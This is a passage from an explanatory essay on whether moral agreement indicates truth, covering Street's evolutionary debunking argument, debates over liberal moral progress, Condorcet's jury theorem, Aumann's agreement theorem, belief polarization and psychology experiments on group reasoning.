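For example, suppose someone initially thinks it 50% likely that the doctor should tell the patient, and expects ideal deliberators to agree on telling with a probability of 0.9 if telling is right and 0.3 if it is not. Learning that the deliberators agreed on telling should raise this person's confidence to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75%. But if a shared upbringing would have led the deliberators to agree on telling with a probability of 0.9 either way, the person's confidence should stay at 50%. These probabilities describe what to expect when you don't know the answer, so they make sense even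 if basic moral truths could not have been different.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

A culturally diverse enough group of deliberators might cancel out the effects of upbringing, but its members would still share an evolutionary history. Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that evolution's influence on our values is a serious problem for realists.

People in very different societies think they have reason to do what helps them survive, they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and they should return favors. Creatures with the opposite values would have left few descendants. Street thinks natural selection shaped basic tendencies, some of which we share with chimpanzees, such as feeling drawn to protect one's young. These tendencies then influenced people's moral judgments, though she does not claim that people inherit the judgments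 directly. She admits that such evolutionary claims are speculative, and argues only about what follows if they are roughly right.

Realists then have to say how these influences relate to independent moral truths. If they are unrelated, our values would match the truth only by luck. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat. Realists could say that our ancestors survived partly because they could recognize moral truths. Street thinks it is a better explanation that parents who valued their children looked after them, and so left more descendants, whether or not it was true that they ought to. She compares such values to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface. Her explanation is simpler because it does not mention moral truths.

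Street argues that reflection may not correct the errors evolution left in our values, because people can test their values only against their other values and the non-moral facts. If most of the values they started with were wrong, they would mostly be using mistaken values to judge other mistaken values. She imagines humans who had evolved to be more like social insects, and who thought their own survival was good only as far as it was useful to the community. Ideal deliberators of that kind might all agree that a dying person's wishes hardly matter. If they and we were answering the same question, and the answer didn't depend on anyone's attitudes, at least one group would be wrong, and more reflection might never reveal which.

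The argument shows that realists have trouble explaining how we could know independent moral truths, not that there are no such truths. Constructivists can explain moral knowledge more easily because, on their view, moral truth depends on what people value, so evolution helped shape that truth by shaping their values.

Enoch, defending realism against this kind of argument, suggests that evolution could have given us roughly correct values even if nobody was detecting moral truths. If survival is generally good, and evolution made us value what helps us survive, many of our values will be about right. Critics object that this assumes the truth of a value judgment that evolution gave us. Realists can reply that we also can't defend our eyesight without relying on what we see. That seems fair as a defense of realism, but it gives little help to someone who hoped to use agreement to find out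 which values are correct, because it already assumes that survival is generally good.

Other realists defend the view that evolution made us able to track moral truth. Artiga (2015), in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, argues that the three main objections to this view fail. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) describes a common response to Street, that her argument would also undermine realism about reasons for belief. It is much harder to accept that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. *Scientific Unity in Street's Darwinian Dilemma* adds that realists can explain both kinds of judgment as the result of an ability to track the truth, and that this unity is a form of simplicity. But the two cases seem different. An ancestor who misjudged the evidence that a lion was nearby would have been in danger because there really was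 a lion. It is harder to see how the truth of a moral claim, apart from the behavior that believing it encourages, could have made a difference to survival.

### The worldwide spread of liberal values

In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, Huemer (2016) reads the turn against slavery and torture as moral discovery and thinks evolution cannot explain it. He defines liberalism broadly as recognizing people's moral equality, respecting individual dignity, and opposing gratuitous coercion and violence. Slavery is now illegal in every country. No country was a democracy by modern standards in 1800, but about half were when Huemer wrote. Europe's murder rate fell from about 35 per 100,000 people a year in 1300 to about 3.

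Huemer argues that these changes happened too fast for genetic evolution. For example, segregation laws in the American South ended in the 1960s, but not because racists had been having fewer children. Liberal values also conflict with some of the biases that evolution would lead us to expect, such as favoring one's own group. So Huemer thinks that if evolution discredits any moral beliefs, it discredits the older, illiberal ones.

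Huemer's own explanation is that people can sometimes work out moral truths by reasoning, as they do in mathematics, but that emotion and custom usually get in the way. In each generation, a few people hold slightly more accurate moral views than their neighbors and persuade them to change. John Locke, for example, argued for tolerating other religions but not atheists, and later reformers, starting from a more tolerant society, could go further. On this view, slavery's injustice made its abolition predictable without physically causing it, since moral beliefs tend to become more accurate and people tend to abolish what they think is seriously unjust. Some ask how we could know about facts that cause nothing, and Huemer replies that mathematical facts cause nothing either.

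Part of this trend has since weakened. Huemer wrote that democracy seemed poised to take over the globe, but the V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group, counted 91 autocracies and 88 democracies in 2024. A reversal of a couple of decades doesn't refute a claim about centuries, though it makes the trend look less inevitable.

Cofnas (2019), in *A debunking explanation for moral progress*, accepts that there has been a trend but explains it without appealing to moral truth. No nomadic foraging group that anthropologists have observed lets one man give direct orders to another. If our distant ancestors lived like this, liberal norms within groups are older than Huemer suggests, and modern liberalization is partly a return to them. Foragers had these norms because most people dislike being bullied. Farming brought larger populations and rulers with armies, which made resistance much harder,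 but oppressed people kept pushing back when they could.

Cofnas thinks successful revolts also inspired others. An enslaved woman known as Bett, later Elizabeth Freeman, heard someone read out the Massachusetts constitution's statement that all men are born free and equal. She sued for her freedom and won. Cofnas asks why the men who demanded equality for themselves didn't see that it applied to slaves, if they had recognized a moral truth. Prosperity and better policing then made life safer, and people who rarely encountered violence became more sensitive to it and more able to empathize with strangers. Some of the decline in violence may not reflect new values. The American murder rate has fallen by about half since the 1990s, and Cofnas doubts that Americans now oppose murder more strongly.

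The pattern of change gives Cofnas's explanation some support. Liberal principles have spread furthest within societies, where people who want better treatment can demand it, and less to foreigners. In a 2017 survey of likely American voters, 57% said the government spent too much on foreign aid and 6% said it spent too little, although aid was less than 1% of the federal budget. But Cofnas acknowledges that concern for animals has also grown, and self-interest cannot explain this because animals cannot protest or vote. The explanation therefore has to rely on empathy, which some realists regard as a way of perceiving moral truth. Cofnas replies that evolution explains empathy too, which raises Street's dilemma again.

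Moral argument could also have helped cause the trend without uncovering independent truths. Hopster (2019), in *Explaining historical moral convergence*, includes reasoning about consistency among the causes of liberalization, along with socialization, economic change, lessons from history, and the need to cooperate. Someone who demands rights for himself may find that he has no good reason to deny them to others. A constructivist could count that as moral progress, since the person has corrected his values by his own standards.

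Cofnas concludes that the spread of liberalism by itself supports neither realism nor its rivals. That seems right about robust realism. Arvan (2021), in *From Rational Self-Interest to Liberalism*, agrees that Cofnas has answered Huemer's argument for robust realism, but thinks the same history supports a different kind of realism. On this view, moral truths are about how people can best achieve their own ends, including ends that come from sympathy. If self-interest leads societies towards liberalism because oppression provokes revolt and leaves nearly everyone worse off in the long run, then self-interest has been tracking moral truth.

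Theories of this kind also make predictions about how societies will change. David Gauthier, for example, argued that people who compete for scarce goods do better if they accept constraints that treat everyone fairly, because others will not freely cooperate on worse terms. Arvan thinks historians and social scientists could test such theories by examining whether societies became liberal in the ways the theories predict. But evidence that people benefit from being fair would support this kind of realism only for someone who already accepts that morality is about what benefits the person acting, which many philosophers would call prudence instead.

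On Arvan's view, what people ought to do still depends on what they want, so the view counts as realism only in the broader sense that does not require independence from human attitudes. Arvan admits that some kings, tyrants and slaveholders may have benefited from oppression throughout their lives. They may have made no mistake about how to get what they wanted, which raises the question of whether moral requirements apply to everyone.

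## What do the theorems on agreement and group accuracy prove?

History leaves it unclear whether people come to agree about morality because they are discovering something. Mathematicians and economists have instead described idealized people precisely and proved what would happen if those people voted or exchanged opinions. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, worked out when a majority is likely to be right, which bears on the correctness claim. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann worked out when two people must agree, which bears on the convergence claim. The proofs are sound, so their relevance depends on how often their assumptions hold.

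### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number of people, n, vote on a yes-or-no question that has a right answer. Each of them has the same probability p of voting correctly, and whether one person is right has no bearing on whether the others are. The probability that the majority is right is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. For example, take three people who are each right 60% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, slightly more often than any one of them.

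If 101 people vote independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right with a probability of about 0.98. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin that is biased towards the truth. With more tosses, the share of correct ones tends to get closer to 60% and is less likely to fall below half. As long as each person's chance of being right is the same and above one half, the majority of a large enough group is almost certain to be right.

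If p is below one half, the same reasoning shows that a majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows. When each person is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right with probability 0.352 and a majority of 101 with probability about 0.02. Such a group would be right more often if it let one randomly chosen member decide.

New members also have to be about as good as the existing ones. Suppose a specialist who is right 90% of the time stops deciding alone and takes a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time. The group will be right only about 79% of the time, because the two colleagues are sometimes both wrong and outvote the specialist.

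### Shared mistakes

The assumption that people make their mistakes independently is much stronger than it sounds. The American doctors who preferred in 1961 not to tell cancer patients their diagnosis filled in their own questionnaires, so they weren't just copying each other's answers. But they had similar training and worked in similar hospitals. The Stanford Encyclopedia calls such influences common causes, and its examples include shared evidence, shared concepts and even a hot or noisy room. A secret ballot doesn't remove them. If one voter is wrong because the evidence is misleading, the others have probably seen it too.

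Suppose something misleads everyone into giving the same wrong answer on a fifth of all questions. On the other questions, each person is right 75% of the time and the mistakes are independent. Each person is then right 60% of the time overall, since 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6, so testing people one at a time would not distinguish them from Condorcet's voters. But large groups of them are right much less often than equally large groups of Condorcet's voters.

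| Group size | Independent voters, each right 60% of the time | Independent voters, each right 40% of the time | Voters right 60% of the time who share a mistake on a fifth of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| 11 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 101 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

No group of this kind, however large, can be right more than 80% of the time. Adding voters cancels out independent mistakes but not shared ones. The same would be true of a group of AI judges trained on the same data.

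Holding the common causes of people's judgments fixed can make the theorem's independence assumption plausible, but it can also make the competence assumption fail. Among people who have all read the same misleading report, the remaining differences may well be independent, but on questions where the report is misleading, each person is more likely to be wrong than right. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes this as a fundamental tension, because independence is plausible only if one holds many circumstances fixed, and competence only if one holds few.

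A weaker theorem avoids the problem by assuming only that circumstances help people at least as often as they mislead them to the same degree. For example, situations in which people are right 70% of the time must be at least as common as situations in which they are right 30% of the time. Larger groups are then still at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their accuracy approaches a ceiling equal to the probability that circumstances favor the truth plus half the probability that they favor neither side.

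Discussion can make people more accurate while destroying the independence of their votes. Each person hears evidence and arguments that only the others had, and so will usually judge better, but they then all base their votes on the same material. Suppose discussion raises everyone's accuracy from 60% to 80%, but afterwards they all give the same answer. The group is then right 80% of the time, whatever its size. Without discussion, a majority vote would be right 64.8% of the time with three people, 78.7% with 15, and 80.1% with 17. Discussion therefore helps a group of three a lot and a group of 15 slightly, but it makes a group of 17 slightly less accurate and a group of 101 much less accurate.

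This is an extreme case, because real discussion rarely makes everyone vote the same way. Discussion can also lower competence if a confident speaker spreads a mistake. The case still suggests that small committees have more to gain from discussion than large electorates do. A group whose members already think alike gains little from discussion, because they have few new considerations to offer each other.

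### Why two people might have to agree

Condorcet's voters never need to change their minds, but the people in Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976) change theirs when they learn each other's opinions. They are Bayesians, meaning they hold their beliefs as probabilities and revise them by the standard rule for conditional probability. A prior is the probability someone starts with, and a posterior is the probability they hold after taking their evidence into account.

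Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. Two people's opinions become common knowledge if they tell each other their opinions and trust each other.

The theorem holds even if neither person knows what evidence the other has. In an example adapted from Aumann's paper, a ball is equally likely to be under any of four cups in a row, A, B, C and D, and the question is whether it is under an end cup. The ball is under A. Alice knows only that it is under A or B, so she thinks the probability that it is under an end cup is 1/2. Bob knows only that it isn't under D, so he thinks the probability is 1/3. Each knows what kind of clue the other has received.

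At this point Alice can work out Bob's opinion and Bob can work out Alice's, and yet they disagree. Their opinions are not common knowledge, because Bob can't tell whether Alice knows his. Then they talk:

1. Alice says "1/2". Bob learns nothing, because she would also have said this if the ball had been under C or D.
2. Bob says "1/3". This makes it common knowledge that the ball isn't under D, since otherwise he would have been certain.
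3. Alice says "1/2" again. If the ball had been under C, she would by now have known it and said "0". So Bob can rule out C, and he moves to 1/2.

The proof generalizes the case in which Alice changed Bob's mind by repeating herself. Once their opinions are common knowledge, both know that the actual situation belongs to a particular set of possible situations. Alice would hold the same opinion in every situation in that set, so her opinion must equal the probability of the event given the whole set. The same is true of Bob's opinion. Because they share a prior, they assign the event the same probability given that set, so their opinions are equal.

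Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, showed that exchanging opinions like this always ends in agreement, as long as the two people share a prior and can each distinguish only finitely many situations. The paper also shows that, for any number of rounds, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting opinions until the last round, when they agree.

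Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis later proved, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), that almost any finite series of opinions could be the beginning of a rational conversation. The only exception is a series in which one person claims complete certainty and the other does not immediately agree. In one of their examples, both people say "1/4" twice and then both move to 3/4. So someone reading a transcript of two debaters repeating themselves can't conclude that either is irrational, and two people who hold the same opinion now may still change their minds.

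In *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson shows that two people with a common prior need at most 1/(δε²) messages to bring their estimates within ε of each other with probability at least 1 − δ, however much each of them knows. To come within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, for example, they need at most 1/(0.25 × 0.25²) = 64 messages. Aaronson had expected to find that agreement takes too long to be practical, which would have explained why honest and rational people disagree in real life.

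The proof uses the average of the squares of their estimates, taken over all the situations they might be in. As long as the two people are still likely to disagree by more than ε, each message adds at least δε² to this average. Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so the average can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages. Working out how to revise an estimate after each message could still be extremely hard. Aaronson designed a procedure for people with limited computing power, but calls it impractical.

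Aaronson also shows how little these conversations resemble ordinary ones. Suppose Bob puts the chance of a useful quantum computer being built by 2050 at 5%, and Alice tells him she puts it at 90%. In real life, she might hope to move him to 10% or 15%. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, she should expect him to move, on average, to 90%.

### Agreement without accuracy

None of this means that what people agree on is true. Two people who ignored all their evidence and both answered "1/2" would agree without any discussion. Aaronson notes that whether the estimates match reality is irrelevant for his purposes.

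Even people who use all their evidence can agree on a poor answer. Suppose the dying patient once filled in an admission form with two boxes, one meaning "tell me everything" and the other "tell my family instead". Ines saw which box the patient ticked but doesn't remember what the boxes meant. Tomas knows what they meant but not which one was ticked. Each thinks there is a 50% chance that the patient asked to be told. If they exchange only their probabilities, they will agree immediately and stop, although they could work out the answer by combining what they know.

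This example has the same structure as one that Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) give in *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*. They also prove that one condition rules out the problem. Two pieces of information are substitutes if each is worth less to someone who already has the other, as with readings from two thermometers in the same room. If two people's pieces of information are substitutes, and remain so whatever part of them they have already revealed, whenever the two people are close to agreement they are also close to what they would believe if they shared everything. The admission form example does not meet this condition, because each piece of information is worthless without the other.

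Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis found that such failures are rare, in the sense that exchanging exact opinions leads people to the pooled answer with probability 1. This is only limited reassurance, because it depends on the opinions being exact. If the probabilities have no special symmetry, people with different evidence will nearly always have at least slightly different opinions, so an exact number can reveal which evidence a person has. A person who says "about fifty-fifty", or only "tell the patient", reveals much less. *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) considers agents who tell each other which action they expect to be best until they agree. The benefit of agreeing in this way falls exponentially with the amount of communication needed to solve the problem.

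People therefore have good reason to share their evidence and arguments as well as their verdicts. Arguments are often like the admission form, since two premises can together support a conclusion that neither supports alone. Ines and Tomas would have solved their problem if either had explained, in a single sentence, why they were unsure.

Pooling all the evidence still doesn't guarantee the truth, because the evidence may be misleading or the shared prior may be wrong. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (2024) restates Aumann's theorem with a prior that is "common and correct", but two people with the same mistaken prior would agree just as quickly. Aaronson admits that he can prove little about people whose priors match each other but not reality, since what happens may be what both thought vanishingly unlikely. Street's evolutionary argument raises the same worry about moral beliefs.

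### Why would people share a prior?

Aumann's theorem does not apply to two people with different priors. Suppose Alice's prior for some claim is 0.7 and Bob's is 0.3, and neither has any evidence. Even if they tell each other these numbers and the numbers become common knowledge, neither has any reason to change their mind.

The economist John Harsanyi argued that rational people should not have different priors, because two people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledged that his theorem might count as evidence against this view, since people who respect each other's opinions still disagree strongly. But he did not think the evidence was conclusive, because each person may suspect the other of a systematic bias.

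Aaronson describes an argument from Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson for Harsanyi's side. If two people's priors differ, something must have caused the difference, such as their friends or their kindergarten teachers. Before that influence, they had the same prior, and only their experiences have differed since. Tracing the causes further back may leave only genetic differences, and it is hard to be confident in an opinion if you know you would have held the opposite one with different genes.

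Aaronson still rejects the common prior in the end. He says that Sunday school partly gives five-year-olds their priors, rather than just evidence for updating a prior over all possible religions. He also thinks that people's priors are part of who they are, so Alice can understand Bob's perspective perfectly well without having to adopt it. He doubts that there is exactly one rational prior, but he denies that every prior is rational for the person who holds it, since the word "rational" would then mean nothing.

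*Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2025) treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement between people and AI systems. It drops the assumption of a common prior, which it describes as unlikely even between two humans, so its agreement procedure has to find one along the way.

### Does shared evidence bring opinions together?

People who start with different priors might still come to agree if they see enough of the same evidence. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem of this kind in 1962. Its main condition, which QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* calls absolute continuity, is roughly that neither person rules out anything the other thinks might happen. Under this condition, if both watch the same stream of data for long enough, their forecasts of the rest of the stream will become almost identical.

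Suppose Alice suspects a coin favors heads and Bob suspects it favors tails, but neither rules out any bias. After seeing ten thousand tosses, they will make nearly the same predictions about the next hundred. If Bob had been completely certain that the coin was fair, no number of tosses would have changed his mind.

The theorem is about forecasts of further evidence, though, which usually aren't what people want to know about. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz point out in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016) that two people can agree about what evidence they will see and still disagree about what it shows.

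Suppose Alice and Bob both think it 50% likely that the doctor should tell the patient the prognosis. They ask a senior doctor, who says yes. Alice thinks that senior doctors are right about such questions 80% of the time. Bob thinks that they are wrong 80% of the time, because the profession has taught them bad habits. After the same report, Alice's probability that the doctor should tell is

0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

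and Bob's is

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

If they ask another two senior doctors, whose errors they regard as independent, and both say yes, Alice's credence will be about 0.985 and Bob's about 0.015. Their moral opinions move towards opposite certainties, yet their forecasts of what the doctors will say match at every step, as Blackwell and Dubins would lead one to expect. After the first yes, for example, both think it 68% likely that the next doctor will also say yes, Alice because she expects both doctors to be right and Bob because he expects both to be wrong. They could settle their moral disagreement only by comparing the doctors' past verdicts with answers they already knew to be right.

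Alice and Bob differ enormously in how they see senior doctors, but Acemoglu and colleagues show that lasting disagreement doesn't require such a large difference. In the usual models of learning, people know how often each kind of evidence would turn up if a claim were true and how often if it were false. Acemoglu and colleagues let people be very slightly unsure of these frequencies. They found that in every model of the usual kind, some forms of this uncertainty, however small, leave people with substantially different beliefs even after unlimited evidence.

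This happens because, in the long run, both people know exactly how often each kind of evidence occurs, but must still judge whether that frequency is more likely if the claim is true or if it is false. That judgment may depend on the ratio of two very small probabilities. Alice and Bob can give nearly all their confidence to the same frequencies and still differ greatly about this ratio. Each can then be almost sure of learning the truth and almost sure that the other will not.

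The result doesn't apply to every kind of uncertainty. In Acemoglu and colleagues' main example, agreement breaks down when surprising frequencies remain fairly plausible, but not when their probability falls off very quickly, as in a normal distribution. They also show that two people's opinions may stay close for a long time before moving apart.

Acemoglu and colleagues give an example in which the same kind of evidence points a different way once there is enough of it. A university president is deciding whether to promote a candidate and hears that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers in the journal would impress her, and five would impress her more. But if the candidate had two thousand, she would start to doubt what she had heard about the journal.

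### When is it rational to polarize?

Alice and Bob started with the same view, but people who already disagree often move further apart. If Alice had begun at 0.6 and Bob at 0.4, the first senior doctor's answer would have moved them to about 0.86 and 0.14. Psychologists call it belief polarization when two people with opposing views see the same evidence and each becomes more confident in their own view. Many have treated it as a sign of irrationality.

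In *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014) argue that belief polarization sometimes follows from correct reasoning. They use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of how variables depend on each other, to work out how people with opposing views should respond to the same evidence. Depending on what else the two people believe, such as how reliable they think a source is, both should become more confident, both should become less confident, or one should become more confident and the other less. In simulations for an earlier paper, *Bayesian Belief Polarization*, Jern and colleagues found polarization relatively common among the Bayesian models they considered.

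This shows that polarization doesn't prove anyone has reasoned badly, but it doesn't show that people who polarize usually reason well. Bob may distrust senior doctors because he has studied their record or because he dislikes what they tend to say. His calculation would be the same either way, but in the second case his low opinion of them would be a bias he brought to it.

The philosopher Kevin Dorst thinks models like these leave out the important fact that people can often predict which way their opinions will move. Before the senior doctor answers, Alice thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or 0.2, which averages to 0.5. She can predict that she and Bob will disagree, but not which of them will favor telling. The standard Bayesian rules always work like this, because they require a person's current opinion to equal the average of the opinions they expect to hold later. But someone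 about to spend a year working in a hospice where everyone favors full disclosure can probably guess which way their views will move.

In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that such predictable shifts can be rational when the evidence is ambiguous, meaning that it isn't obvious how a rational person would respond to it. He assumes that rational people can expect new evidence to help them make better decisions, and proves that on this assumption ambiguity is necessary and sufficient for predictable polarization to be rational. Moral evidence often seems ambiguous in this way. For example, it is hard to say how much one patient's story of feeling betrayed should affect someone's view of families in general. If Dorst is right, good reasoners who discuss the prognosis case in different company could predictably end up further apart. Groups also polarize in laboratories, but this doesn't show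 how much of that polarization is rational.

### What moral questions lack

A jury theorem assumes a right answer that does not depend on the vote or on the discussion before it. This doesn't require moral realism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, moral facts as constructivists understand them would also qualify, provided that the society had settled them before the group started its work. But if the group's own deliberation is supposed to create the answer, its members have nothing yet to be right or wrong about, and the theorem does not apply.

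Moral questions also lack agreed feedback. A weather forecaster finds out the next day whether it rained, so the forecaster can learn from mistakes and other people can learn which forecasters to trust. No later event will show in this way whether the doctor was right to tell the patient. The doctor might learn that the patient was grateful or stopped eating, but Ines and Tomas disagree partly about how much these outcomes matter. Without agreed feedback, Alice and Bob could consult senior doctors all their lives and never find out which of them had judged the doctors correctly.

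A common prior is even harder to defend for basic moral claims than for factual ones. Harsanyi traces differences of opinion to differences in information, but Ines and Tomas accept all the same facts. Someone who thinks they must still share a prior has to say that at least one of them has made a mistake, which brings back Smith's problem of saying what the mistake is. Ines and Tomas may also differ in what they want rather than in what they believe, in which case they have no conflicting probabilities for Aumann's theorem to bring together. Aaronson mentions morality as an area where people may mean different things by the same words. He notes that a common prior would solve this too, because it would include shared probabilities for every possible meaning, but this makes the assumption more demanding.

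Finally, it is doubtful whether people are right about hard moral questions more than half the time. They probably are right that often on moral questions in general, most of which are easy. To check this for the hard ones, we would need hard moral questions whose answers we already knew. If we choose ones that now seem settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, we are grading people by our own opinions.

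The doubt remains even when the majority is large. If doctors vote independently and each has the same probability of being right, the share who are right will be close to that probability. In the later survey, 97% of doctors preferred to tell cancer patients their diagnosis. Under those assumptions, each doctor's probability of being right on that question was either about 97% or about 3%, and we can't tell which from the vote alone.

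## When does discussion lead groups to the correct answer?

Nobody has an answer key for hard moral questions, but psychologists can measure how often real groups find the truth by giving them other questions with known answers. On some puzzles, one person who is right can usually convince a group in which everyone else is wrong. On other tasks, groups regularly miss an answer they could have worked out from what their members already knew.

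### A puzzle that groups solve and individuals don't

The psychologist Peter Wason introduced the selection task in 1966. Four cards lie on a table, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides show A, D, 6 and 3. Someone claims that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check this?

Most people choose only the A, or the A and the 6. The correct choice is the A and the 3. A vowel on the back of the 3 would refute the claim, but nothing on the back of the 6 could, because the claim allows any number to go with a consonant.

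When David Moshman and Molly Geil gave this puzzle to college students in 1998, about 9% of those working alone solved it, compared with at least 70% of small groups. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* lists two later comparisons with smaller gains, from 9% to 50% and from 20% to 63%. In six studies reported in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning*, Mercier, Trouche and colleagues asked people to guess how well individuals and groups would do on the task. Even specialists underestimated how much discussion helps.

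Larger groups are more likely to include someone who can solve the puzzle alone. But if 9% of people can do so, only about 43% of randomly chosen groups of six will include such a person (1 − 0.91⁶). A success rate of 70% is hard to explain unless some groups found the answer together even though no member started with it.

### Does the best argument win, or the most confident person?

People who are right may also be more confident, and the others may simply defer to them. In a 1997 experiment by Paul Zarnoth and Janet Sniezek, pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. When the more confident partner was right, all 24 pairs adopted that partner's answer, and when that partner was wrong, 7 of 12 pairs still did.

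Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tried to separate the influence of arguments from that of confidence. They asked students in Paris to solve short problems such as this one: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? (It costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.) Each student then read an earlier participant's printed argument, with no tone of voice or phrase like "it's obvious" to signal confidence. Students who were wrong and read an argument for the right answer switched to it in 18 out of 40 cases. Students who were right and read an argument for the wrong answer switched in none of 35 cases.

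The next experiment used a harder puzzle. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't, and if she is unmarried, Paul is looking at her. Most people say it's impossible to tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married.

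Trouche and colleagues gave 166 people who had chosen the usual wrong answer a single argument for the right one. After reading it, 65 changed their minds, and 62 of those could then explain the right answer correctly. People who had been most sure of their wrong answer were no less likely to switch. To test whether people were persuaded only because the argument sounded good, the researchers changed the question so that the same argument no longer worked. It then misled only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly.

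In a third experiment, Swiss students tried the puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 of the groups that Trouche and colleagues analyzed, at least one member had solved the puzzle alone. All 11 reached the right answer, including four in which the most confident member had been wrong. In five of the groups, a single student persuaded everyone else, where a majority vote would have given the wrong answer. *The potential for effective reasoning guides children's preference for small group discussion* attributes this advantage over majority rule to discussion. Three more groups solved the puzzle although none of their members had done so alone.

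Many of the students had also learned something. When they later worked alone on two new puzzles, including one where "cannot be determined" was actually the right answer, 39% got both right. That would have been hard for someone who had merely deferred to a confident classmate.

People seem to need each other's arguments, not just each other's answers. Claidière, Trouche and Mercier found in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* that the counterintuitive answer to a reasoning problem spread through large groups when people could discuss it, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers. Ordinary people apparently learn much less from a bare opinion than the ideal Bayesians in Aumann's theorem can.

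Confidence still matters on some problems. Trouche and colleagues gave French ten-year-olds three arithmetic puzzles. On two of them, children who had the right answer convinced their group in 14 of 15 cases. On the other puzzle, they did so in only 8 of 13, and the most confident child often persuaded the group of a wrong answer. That puzzle was a version of an old problem in which a trader buys a horse for $60, sells it for $70, buys it back for $80 and sells it for $90. The trader makes $20, but many people say $10. Trouche and colleagues suggest that children who understood the puzzle may have found it difficult to contradict a confident classmate. Perhaps these children could show how to get the right total but not what was wrong with their classmate's calculation.

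Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that people who were alone in having the right answer, and unsure of it, tended not to mention it. The problems were multiple choice, so some of these people may have guessed and had no argument to offer. Aramovich and Larson also point out that few researchers have watched groups directly, so it is unclear how often the members who are right demonstrate the solution to the others.

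### Why other people's arguments help

In 2011 Hugo Mercier and the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber proposed an explanation, the argumentative theory of reasoning. They think human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, not for thinking alone. People trying to persuade others look for reasons on only one side and needn't work hard on them until somebody objects, while listeners need to tell good arguments from bad ones to avoid being misled. So we should expect people to be biased and lazy when they produce arguments, but more demanding and objective when they evaluate other people's.

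If this is right, a person thinking alone will mostly find more reasons for their first answer, while group members who disagree will look for faults in each other's answers. Mercier adds in a 2016 review that the more opinions conflict, the more people evaluate arguments rather than produce them, and the better the outcome.

*Correct Me if I'm Wrong* (2018) describes an experiment that fits the theory. Participants estimated how far emissions must fall to stop carbon dioxide from building up in the atmosphere, which people tend to underestimate badly. Ten minutes of discussion in groups of four significantly improved the answers, but discussion in pairs and ten minutes of solitary reflection did not. Accounts of ideal deliberation usually give people ample time to think, but in this experiment extra time did little for people who spent it alone.

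An important objection to the theory is that people often evaluate arguments badly too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people find more fault with evidence against their views than with evidence for them. Mercier and Sperber reply that people who dislike a conclusion go back to producing arguments when they look for objections to it, and that this search is as biased as any other. Trouche and colleagues suggest that the argument about Linda avoided this problem because it was so simple that people saw the point before they could look for objections.

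This reply is plausible, but it limits the benefits that the theory predicts from discussion. If people evaluate an argument fairly only when they can grasp it immediately or don't mind where it leads, discussion may help least with the questions they care about most. Trouche and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still need to test their explanation with other arguments and beliefs.

People's goals may matter as well. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Reasoning and Argumentation*, discussion seems to improve performance when people have common incentives but disagree about something. Common incentives may not always be necessary, though. In *Collective Induction Without Cooperation*, people who competed in auctions based on the Wason task learned as much as people who discussed it in cooperative groups. But they could tell from their earnings whether they were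 right, and this feedback was one of the main reasons they learned.

### What makes an answer demonstrable?

Demonstrability is the degree to which a correct answer, once someone proposes it, can be shown to be correct to others in terms they accept. The psychologist Patrick Laughlin used this idea to explain why some groups need only one member who is right. With Alan Ellis, he described four conditions in 1986:

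1. The group shares a system of concepts for judging answers, such as arithmetic.
2. There is enough information to find the answer.
3. Members who are wrong can recognize the right answer when someone proposes it.
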